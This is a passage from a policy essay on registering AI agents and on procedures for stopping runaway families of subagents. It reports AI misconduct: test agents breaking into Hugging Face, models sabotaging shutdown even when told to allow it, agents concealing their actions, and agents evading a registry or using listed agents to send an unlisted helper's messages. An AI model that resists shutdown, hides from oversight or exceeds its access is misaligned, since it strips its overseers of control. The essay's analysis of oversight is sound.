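| Independent third party | Whatever principals and hosts report | Its own errors and break-ins | The names behind many identifiers |
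| State | Whatever the law makes people report | Its own agents, and how it uses the data | A whole country's records |

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single actor can ensure that AI agents are reliable and secure. No single actor can keep track of them either, since each keeper lacks something that another has. The wholesaler should keep the full registry, and its hosts should report the agents they start. An outside keeper then needs only enough information to trace an agent to the wholesaler when something goes wrong.

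### Licence plates for agents

Hadfield and colleagues propose an outside registry of roughly this kind. An agent registers with a third party, which ties it to a principal and gives it a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", which they compare to a licence plate. A supplier who sees the identifier learns little from it, but can ask the registry to trace the agent to a person or company if necessary.

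In computer identity standards, "pairwise" means that each organisation sees a different identifier, so two chair suppliers couldn't compare records and discover that the same agent had written to both. This would give the wholesaler's agents more privacy than its delivery drivers, whose licence plates look the same to everyone.

Suppliers would decide how much to check. A supplier sending only a catalogue could ignore the agent's identity, while one sending a free sample might confirm that the agent's identifier exists. For a $6,000 order, a supplier could ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile, such as its spending limit, if the agent permits this. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive information and release it only through legal process, after an agent's actions had caused harm.

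The escrow also protects against break-ins if the registry stores only a reference number and the escrow holder keeps the matching name. An intruder would then have to break into both to find out who is behind an identifier.

Hadfield and colleagues argue that their scheme needs no new law or government body, because companies could start by adopting existing and proposed standards. This is an advantage, since suppliers could use the scheme before a legislature acts. But a voluntary scheme depends on suppliers asking for identifiers. Hadfield and colleagues introduce theirs with the case of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and warn that future attackers may be harder to trace. However, an attacker's agent would have no reason to register.

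### Why registration might have to be compulsory

Arbel and colleagues go further. They propose companies called A-corps, which humans would own and AIs would run, and a public national registry that would record each A-corp's owner and public keys. An agent signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine. Web browsers check websites in much the same way.

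The registry could also show what each agent is authorized to do. An entry might allow an agent to commit its A-corp to no more than $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. A larger order would fail automatically. Arbel and colleagues consider this better than current company law, under which a seller may have to guess whether an employee had authority to sign.

They expect many businesses to prefer registered agents anyway, because a registered A-corp has property to claim if something goes wrong. But they give four reasons why voluntary adoption will fall short:

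- Some victims never chose to deal with the agent. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its registration.
- An agent may lie about its identity or claim to belong to somebody else's A-corp.
- Both sides may want secrecy, as when a money launderer uses a platform that asks no questions.
- Honest businesses may prefer not to look too closely, because checks cost money and drive customers away, and nobody can blame a seller for what he didn't know.

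The last reason matters most in ordinary trade. Firms rushed to get Legal Entity Identifiers just before European investment firms had to demand them, which supports this. Compulsory registration does less to prevent lying, because a liar will also ignore a duty to register. The signature check catches liars, and the law can ensure that someone performs it.

Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents taking economically significant actions to belong to a registered A-corp and show its credentials, and would require businesses to check those credentials. A business that didn't check might share liability for any resulting harm. People buying things for themselves would have no new duties. But to check every agent, a shop first has to know which of its customers are agents. Hadfield and colleagues worry that people will end up having to prove they are not AIs.

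The A-corp proposal is less clear about privacy. Arbel and colleagues compare it to paying by card, where the shop checks the card but only the bank knows who holds it, unless legal process requires the bank to disclose the name. But they also write that A-corps "publicly tie AI actions to known humans". If anyone may read the owner's name in the registry, the card comparison fails, because anyone dealing with an A-corp could look the name up. For the comparison to hold, the registry would have to keep the name private, which would make it resemble the escrow that Hadfield and colleagues propose.

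The two proposals differ mainly on whether the law should require businesses to check. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill to create companies run by AI, and that a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" appeared in Delaware in July 2026.

### What governments have done

China has come closest to a national registry of agents. On 8 May 2026 three of its government bodies issued joint opinions on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates in full. The opinions call on officials to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms", wording that doesn't oblige anyone to register. The platforms would manage agents' digital identities, help people find agents, and hold information about each agent's developer, deployment and any certificates.

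Another passage of the opinions does provide for filing requirements, testing and recalls, but only in sensitive sectors and key industries, where regulators will decide what agents may be used for. For lower-risk work, such as office tasks, the opinions rely mainly on companies to assess themselves and report information. The wholesaler's purchasing agent would probably count as lower-risk.

A full registry would have to be very large. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official repeated a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027.

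Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that China also released its first national standard for connecting agents on 26 June. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026) explains how registration works. A registration service provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique identity code and issues credentials. The provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

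The standard is only guidance so far, but China's standards agency plans to make the rules on identity codes mandatory after pilot projects, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a notice for European companies. 第一财经's *给"AI"发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that officials issued the first codes in July, to just over 2,000 agents in key industries. If every subagent needed its own code, 26 coding sessions like the one with 79 subagents would have used them all.

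A ministry notice of 6 November came closest to imposing a duty. It covers phones, tablets and wearable devices sold with agents already installed, which must pass extra tests before they can connect to the telephone network. According to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), agents used on these devices should carry a unique identity code, with reference to the June standard. 周 (2026) adds in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, a Xinhua report, that app developers will be asked to declare whether agents may operate their apps. An identity code helps to trace a phone's assistant, but it doesn't give anyone a list of the tasks the assistant has delegated.

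China's rules on humanlike chatbots, in force since 15 July 2026, are a separate matter. They address the concern that people may become emotionally dependent on AI companions, according to the privacy association IAPP.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and to tie that identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department. These links would give the wholesaler much of what it needs to fill in the parent and owner fields. The framework is voluntary, but existing laws still hold organisations responsible for what their agents do.

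The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. The same month, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for comments on a proposed project to test how companies can use existing identity standards to identify their agents, limit their access and trace their actions. The project could show the wholesaler how to build its gate, but it doesn't require the wholesaler to build one.

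The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI products with high-risk uses to register them in an EU database, most of which the public can read. Public authorities that use these products must register too. An agent that screens job applicants would probably need an entry, while one that orders chairs would not. A single entry covers the product, however many copies are running.

A 2026 amendment delayed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported that July. The European Commission had also wanted to stop requiring entries from providers who decide that their product is exempt from the high-risk rules, but governments and the European Parliament kept that requirement. This was sensible, because otherwise a provider could leave the database just by deciding it was exempt, and outsiders would have no list of these decisions to check.

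| Measure | What it covers | Duty to register agents? |
|---|---|---|
| China, opinions of May 2026 | Registration platforms, and filing in sensitive sectors | No general duty |
| China, standard of June 2026 | Identity codes and credentials | Not yet |
| China, notice of November 2026 | Agents on phones and similar devices | They should carry a code |
| Singapore, framework of January 2026 | Identities for agents inside organisations | No |
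| United States, NIST and NCCoE | Standards and a proposed project | No |
| EU, database under the AI Act | High-risk AI products | Only as products, from December 2027 |

None of these measures obliges a company to list its running agents and their subagents.

### The case against wide access

A registry of agents is also a record of what people do. Suppose the purchasing manager has an agent of her own, which she asks to find a divorce lawyer or a clinic. Anyone who read the purpose field in the agent's entry would learn about her marriage or her health. A government could search the purposes of millions of agents for people organising a protest, and it wouldn't need to watch anybody because people would have reported their own plans.

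If every supplier asks the registry whether an identifier is valid, the registry's keeper learns which agents deal with which suppliers, even when pseudonyms replace names. Browsers' checks of website certificates had the same weakness. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, closed its checking service in August 2025, mainly because each request could reveal which site a person was visiting.

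An agent registry could avoid these lookups by giving each agent a signed credential that suppliers can check themselves, and publishing a list of cancelled credentials for them to download. If suppliers download the list once an hour, an agent could go on passing checks for up to an hour after its credential is cancelled. A bank about to make a large payment could still check with the registry directly.

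Companies have secrets too. The wholesaler's entries would reveal to its current chair supplier that it was looking for another. Public spending limits, as in the A-corp proposal, would also weaken its position in negotiations, because a seller who knows that an agent may spend $500 has little reason to quote $350.

If the registry hides an agent's spending limit but tells sellers whether the agent may spend a certain amount, a seller can still work out the limit. By halving the range with each question, the seller could find any limit up to $10,000, to the nearest dollar, in 14 questions, because $2^{14} = 16{,}384$. The registry should answer only about an order that the agent has already signed, so that the seller learns whether that order is valid and nothing about larger ones.

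Criminals could also search a detailed registry for agents that hold payment cards or run on a model with a known fault. A competitor could use the instructions for stopping an agent to shut down the wholesaler's purchasing. If the registry were public, an attacker could compare thousands of companies and pick the easiest target. That risk remains even if good security shouldn't depend on secrecy and an intruder in the wholesaler's network could find its agents anyway. Outsiders don't need to know an agent's host, model version or stop instructions, so those fields should stay in the wholesaler's own registry.

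The last objection is that registration may burden small developers more than large companies. A large AI company can build registration into its product once, whereas a developer working alone may have to deal with a different registry in each country. People who run open-weight models on their own computers have no AI company to register for them. Businesses that share liability for unregistered agents may also decide to accept only agents from a few well-known companies, even if others have registered properly. Honest hobbyists would then lose access, while criminals would carry on without registering. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that tight limits on payments could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have less oversight.

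Requiring registration only for risky actions, such as opening a bank account, would spare most small developers. Registration could also be cheap if the registry checked each principal once and then let it issue identifiers for its own agents at no charge, whatever model they run on. Dropping the check on principals would be a mistake, because the open registries on blockchains filled up with empty entries. Even with these changes, a requirement to register will exclude some harmless agents whose owners never register them.

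### What happened when the EU opened its ownership registers

The EU has already argued over who may read registers of companies' beneficial owners. In 2015 it required its members to keep these registers, which people outside government and banking could consult only if they had a legitimate interest. In 2018 it gave everyone access to at least each owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the nature and size of their stake.

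Two cases from Luxembourg challenged this. A company owner, known as WM, argued that publication would expose him and his family to risks such as kidnapping and extortion. The company Sovim raised similar fears about its owner. The body that runs the register had refused both requests to restrict access.

On 22 November 2022, in *WM and Sovim v Luxembourg Business Registers*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule on public access. The court accepted that fighting money laundering is a legitimate aim and that open registers can help. But it found that public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and to the protection of personal data. An unlimited number of people could use the registers to find out about an owner's wealth and investments, and owners could do little about misuse once others had copied the data.

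The court then asked whether public access was strictly necessary. The European Commission argued that the EU had dropped the earlier "legitimate interest" test because the term was hard to define. The court replied that this difficulty didn't justify opening the registers to everyone. It also found that exemptions for owners in exceptional danger didn't provide enough protection. The judges added that fighting money laundering is mainly the job of public authorities and businesses such as banks.

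Luxembourg, the Netherlands and other countries quickly closed their registers to the general public. But the court had said that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest, as do people who want to know who owns a company before doing business with it. A directive passed in 2024 turned this into detailed rules, which EU countries had to apply by 10 July 2026. Registers normally have 12 working days to decide on a request. They must log who looks at the data, but they may not tell an owner which journalist looked them up.

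A public registry of agents would probably face the same test in the EU wherever its entries identify people. Its defenders would have to explain why a stranger needs to know that a self-employed designer has an agent looking for a tax adviser. Large companies' agents raise fewer privacy problems if their entries give a department's contact address instead of an employee's name.

The test of legitimate interest would suit agents well, but the procedure is far too slow. A supplier can't wait 12 working days to find out whether he should fill an order. Software could let him in at once if he has a message signed by the agent, because the message proves that he is dealing with it. People with no such message would have to explain their interest to a human reviewer. For the wholesaler, access might look like this:

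| Reader | What they can learn | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier dealing with an agent | Whether the agent is registered and may place this order | A message signed by the agent |
| Victim of harm | A contact who must reply within a set time | Evidence of the agent's action |
| Police | The principal's name and the relevant entries | A court order or similar legal authority |
| Auditor | The full registry, under a duty of confidentiality | An appointment by the wholesaler or a regulator |
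| General public | How many agents are registered, and how many complaints the registry has received | Nothing |

Arrangements like these protect people who have nothing to hide, but they also make some wrongdoing harder to find. Global Witness was able to download the whole register of British companies, which is how it discovered that a few people controlled thousands of them. Nobody could have found this by asking about one company at a time, and no single company's customers had reason to suspect it. Researchers would similarly need data on all the agents to find one person behind hundreds of scam agents.

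The keeper of an outside registry could give approved researchers a copy that replaces each principal's name with a code, using the same code for all of that principal's agents. This would reveal suspicious clusters, and a court could then order the keeper to release the names. But start times and tasks may identify a principal even without a name. The chair supplier would recognise a company that started looking for office chairs on 2 November. Researchers should therefore get only approximate dates and broad kinds of task, which will make some clusters harder to see.

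## Using the registry to find and stop a family of agents

After the purchasing manager closed the root agent on 9 November, two live entries remained in the registry. She could cancel the chair agent's job and delete the price checker's schedule herself in a few minutes. A family of several hundred agents is harder to stop, especially if it keeps growing while she works, so she needs a procedure the company has agreed on beforehand.

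### Recognising whose agents they are

People start the procedure only once they realise that their own agents are causing the trouble. OpenAI took nine days to realise this in one case, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI investigated after an alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop.

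A bare list of agents would probably not have shortened those nine days, since OpenAI was running the tests itself. A record of where each agent ran and which internet addresses it used would have been more useful, because staff could have searched it for the times and addresses in a victim's report. The wholesaler could check each complaint against its registry on the day it arrives.

### The steps in order

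Suppose a supplier complains about strange emails, and the manager traces them to a family that is spawning 100 agents a minute. She should then take these steps:

1. Block new spawning, including any schedules that would start more agents.
2. List the root agent's descendants and save the list.
3. Stop them, parents before children.
4. Check by discovery that nothing is still running.
5. Account for every entry on the list.
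6. Record what nobody could find.

She first blocks the family from adding agents, because otherwise the list would be out of date before she finished reading it. If she takes three minutes to stop the family, it can add up to 300 agents in that time. Even if she stopped the parents at a steady pace and the new agents spawned none of their own, there would be about 150 new agents left to stop. Because a block is easy to undo and lets the family continue its existing work, she can use it on suspicion alone.

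The software that starts agents may have accepted some requests just before the block. Before she makes the list, the software should cancel these requests or let them finish, then confirm that none are left.

The operator has to list all the agents in the family before stopping any of them, because stopping an agent can erase its links to the others, as happens with processes on Unix-like systems. Stopping parent agents first prevents them from noticing that a subagent is gone and giving its work to another agent. Withdrawing each agent's passwords when it is stopped limits what any agent that keeps running can do.

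Engineers call an agent interruptible if people can pause, redirect, stop or reverse what it does, and the agent can't tamper with their means of doing so. Asking an agent to stop doesn't meet this standard. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites tests of thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. But a model can act only through ordinary software that turns its output into actions, and the manager can stop that software whatever the model writes.

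Discovery works best after the stop, because any family member it finds then is a survivor. Before the stop, the agents that would survive it are hard to pick out among the hundreds she is about to stop anyway. If a host doesn't confirm that an agent has ended, she should assume it is still running. Victorian railways had a similar rule. Guards placed small explosive charges on the track to warn approaching trains, and an 1898 rule book, which Perez quotes, told drivers who heard one go off to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

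To account for an entry, somebody has to establish whether the agent has stopped and what it left behind. Perez points out that stopping an agent cannot undo messages it has already sent or orders it has already placed, and that work it has scheduled may still go ahead. If the chair agent ordered forty chairs that morning, they will arrive unless somebody cancels the order.

The last record covers hosts that didn't reply, parents with no entry and activity nobody could explain. It needs a responsible person and a date for another search, or colleagues will assume the whole family has stopped. The company should lift the block once somebody has fixed the cause, however long that takes. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it set no date for the aircraft's return, and later required specific corrections to each plane before it could fly again.

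### Stopping the family of 781

In the earlier example of a family of 781 agents, the registry listed an average of only 645 because of gaps in reporting. Stopping every listed agent would leave the other 136 running, and a block that identifies the family by its registry entries would miss them too. If these 136 kept up their share of the family's 100 new agents a minute, they would add about 17 a minute, or more than 500 in half an hour, even if the new agents spawned none themselves.

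The block should therefore cover all the company's computing accounts for as long as the search takes. This delays other people's work but doesn't destroy it. At the company that starts 6,000 agents an hour, a three-minute block would hold up about 300 starts.

The computing account is a second way to find members of the family. Suppose that 120 of the 136 unlisted agents run on the company's account with one hosting firm, and the other 16 run elsewhere. Another 40 agents on the same account do other jobs, such as processing invoices. These numbers are invented.

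| Method | Family members stopped | Family members still running | Other agents stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every agent on the list | 645 | 136 | 0 |
| Then close the whole account | 765 | 16 | 40 |
| Or stop only what has no entry for another job | 765 | 16 | 7 |

The last row assumes that the registry lists the same share of the other agents as of the family, so 33 of the 40 have entries and can keep running. The manager can spare them only because someone had also registered agents not involved in the incident.

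According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so in June 2026 it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored worldwide access to the publicly released one on 1 July, nearly three weeks later.

The acceptable number of mistakes depends on what the family can do. If it has the payment card, stopping it is worth interrupting seven invoice agents by mistake. If it only reads catalogues, the manager can pause the 127 agents on the account that have no entry for another job and check each one, which would take about two hours at a minute each.

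The 16 agents on other machines are harder to reach. Perez lists six places where somebody could halt an agent system, from the model to the power supply. Different firms often control these places, and a halt at one can leave activity running at another. The manager could ask the AI company to suspend the wholesaler's account. This might disable some of the 16 wherever they run, but it would also disable every other agent using that account. A program might also switch to another model or finish instructions it had already received.

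### Who may give the order

After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge the authority to order one. At Toyota, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop the whole factory, without fear of punishment.

The wholesaler could use both rules. Any employee could block spawning, because a mistaken block wastes only a few minutes. The family's named owner, a deputy or whoever is on call would decide whether to stop it. Closing a shared account would need approval from someone responsible for all the jobs on it.

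The company also has to guard against false orders. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop order should therefore go through a verified staff account to the software that runs the agents, so that the agents don't decide whether it is genuine.

Someone with the authority to stop agents also needs the means to do it. Perez had two language models classify reports of AI incidents. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents analyzed, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but the means or authority was missing, agent systems mostly lacked the technical means. These figures are rough because they depend on what the reports mentioned, but they support Perez's proposal that everyone whose help is needed for a stop should agree on a plan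 before the agents start work. The wholesaler's contract with its hosting firm could include a phone number that somebody answers at night and a deadline for confirming that the agents have stopped.

People with the authority and means to stop a family of agents may still hesitate. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but a study that Perez cites found that they do so only about 3% of the time. Stock exchanges avoid this problem by halting trading automatically when prices cross a preset limit. The wholesaler's software could similarly block spawning when a family passes 200 agents, and leave a person to decide whether to stop the agents already running.

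### Agents that need time to stop

Stopping a machine abruptly can be dangerous. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train. The locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes, and the hand brakes alone couldn't hold the train. It rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment, fire and explosions killed 47 people.

If the manager stops a purchasing agent after it has paid a supplier but before it has recorded the payment, somebody may pay again. Each registry entry should therefore specify whether the agent must stop at once, finish its current step, or hand its work to a named person. The last two options need a time limit, after which the software stops the agent anyway. The manager should choose when she approves the task, and set a rule for subagents that she doesn't approve individually. An agent that asks for more time during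 an incident shouldn't get it, because a hijacked agent could make the same request.

Pausing an agent is often better than shutting it down, if the software allows it. A pause preserves the agent's memory for investigators and lets the agent resume if the alarm was false.

Perez also recommends a delay before some actions become irreversible, such as holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the wholesaler held every card payment for an hour, the manager could cancel the chair agent's latest purchases instead of asking suppliers for refunds. Urgent payments would need an exception.

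### Rehearsing the stop

Two accidents on one escalator near Boston suggest that reminding people how to stop a machine can help. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of the escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped another rider that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but they are a good reason to practise stopping machines.

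The wholesaler could rehearse a stop by starting a harmless family of 100 agents and leaving 20 of them out of the registry. Someone who doesn't know which 20 would then carry out the whole procedure while a colleague timed each step and counted the agents still running at the end. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that an independent person observe such tests.

If the discovery check finds all 20, the company can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of agents like these, by the same calculation as for the auditor's 300 faultless entries. If the test included only five unlisted agents and the check found them all, that figure would fall to 55%. Neither result would show how well the check finds agents that somebody has hidden more carefully.

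The wholesaler could rehearse stopping each family of agents every three months if the family can spend money, and once a year if it can't. It should also rehearse whenever it changes its hosting firm or the software that starts its agents, because the old instructions for stopping them may no longer work. At least one rehearsal should take place at night, with the deputy in charge.

### Agents with a reason to stay off the list

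A serious objection to registries is that they mostly list the least worrying agents. An intruder won't register their agents, and an employee who runs a private business on the company's computers probably won't either. Agents may also have their own reasons to hide. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal their actions.

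If the objection is right, the 645 agents on the list may be mostly harmless, and the dangerous ones may be among the 136 that keep running. A manager who reads that 645 agents have stopped could then wrongly conclude that the incident is over.

Such agents may be uncommon. Perez stresses that experiments show what models can do under artificial pressure, not how often they do it in practice. In one benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the least frequent kinds of misbehaviour, but it still occurred about 16% of the time, which is far too often for a company with hundreds of agents to ignore.

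Defenders of registries can reply that a gate makes it harder to operate unlisted, since an agent without an entry has to steal or borrow the access it needs. Registering harmless agents also makes hidden ones easier to spot, even if no dangerous agent ever registers. Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary agents and five hidden ones, and discovery finds them all. If only 60% of the ordinary agents have entries, there are 405 unlisted agents to check, and one in 81 is a hidden one. If 99% have entries, there are only 15, which is few enough for staff to investigate properly, and one in three is a hidden one.

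The reply works well against an intruder's agent on the office server, provided the discovery software recognises it as an agent. It also helps somewhat against an agent that registers with a false purpose. The gate lets that agent through, but once somebody becomes suspicious, the manager can look up in its entry where it runs and how to stop it.

The reply fails against an agent that needs nothing from the company, such as a scammer's agent that emails suppliers from a free account.

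It also fails if listed agents help unlisted ones. Suppose the chair agent starts a helper on an outside service and sends the helper's emails from its own mailbox. Every message then comes from a listed agent with a valid password, so the helper can use the mailbox without being listed itself. A search of the company's machines won't find the helper either. If the manager stops the chair agent, the helper keeps running and may find another listed agent to send its messages.

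So the reply depends on registered agents creating only registered descendants and refusing to work for unregistered agents. "Corrigibility" (2015) proposed a similar condition, that a corrigible agent create only corrigible agents. An agent could break these rules without meaning harm, just because an outside service is faster. If agents followed them 99% of the time, the company that starts 6,000 agents an hour would still get about 60 unregistered ones every hour.

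The company can enforce part of the rule, even if its agents don't cooperate, by limiting which outside services they may contact. But a purchasing agent has to visit many unfamiliar websites to find suppliers, so its limits can't be very tight. For the rest of the rule, the company has to rely on the agents' training, which it can test during rehearsals. For example, it could give agents a job that would go faster with an unregistered helper and count how many start one. A low count would be good evidence that agents rarely break the rule through carelessness. It would be much weaker evidence about deceptive agents, because models in such experiments often suspect they are being tested, as Perez notes.
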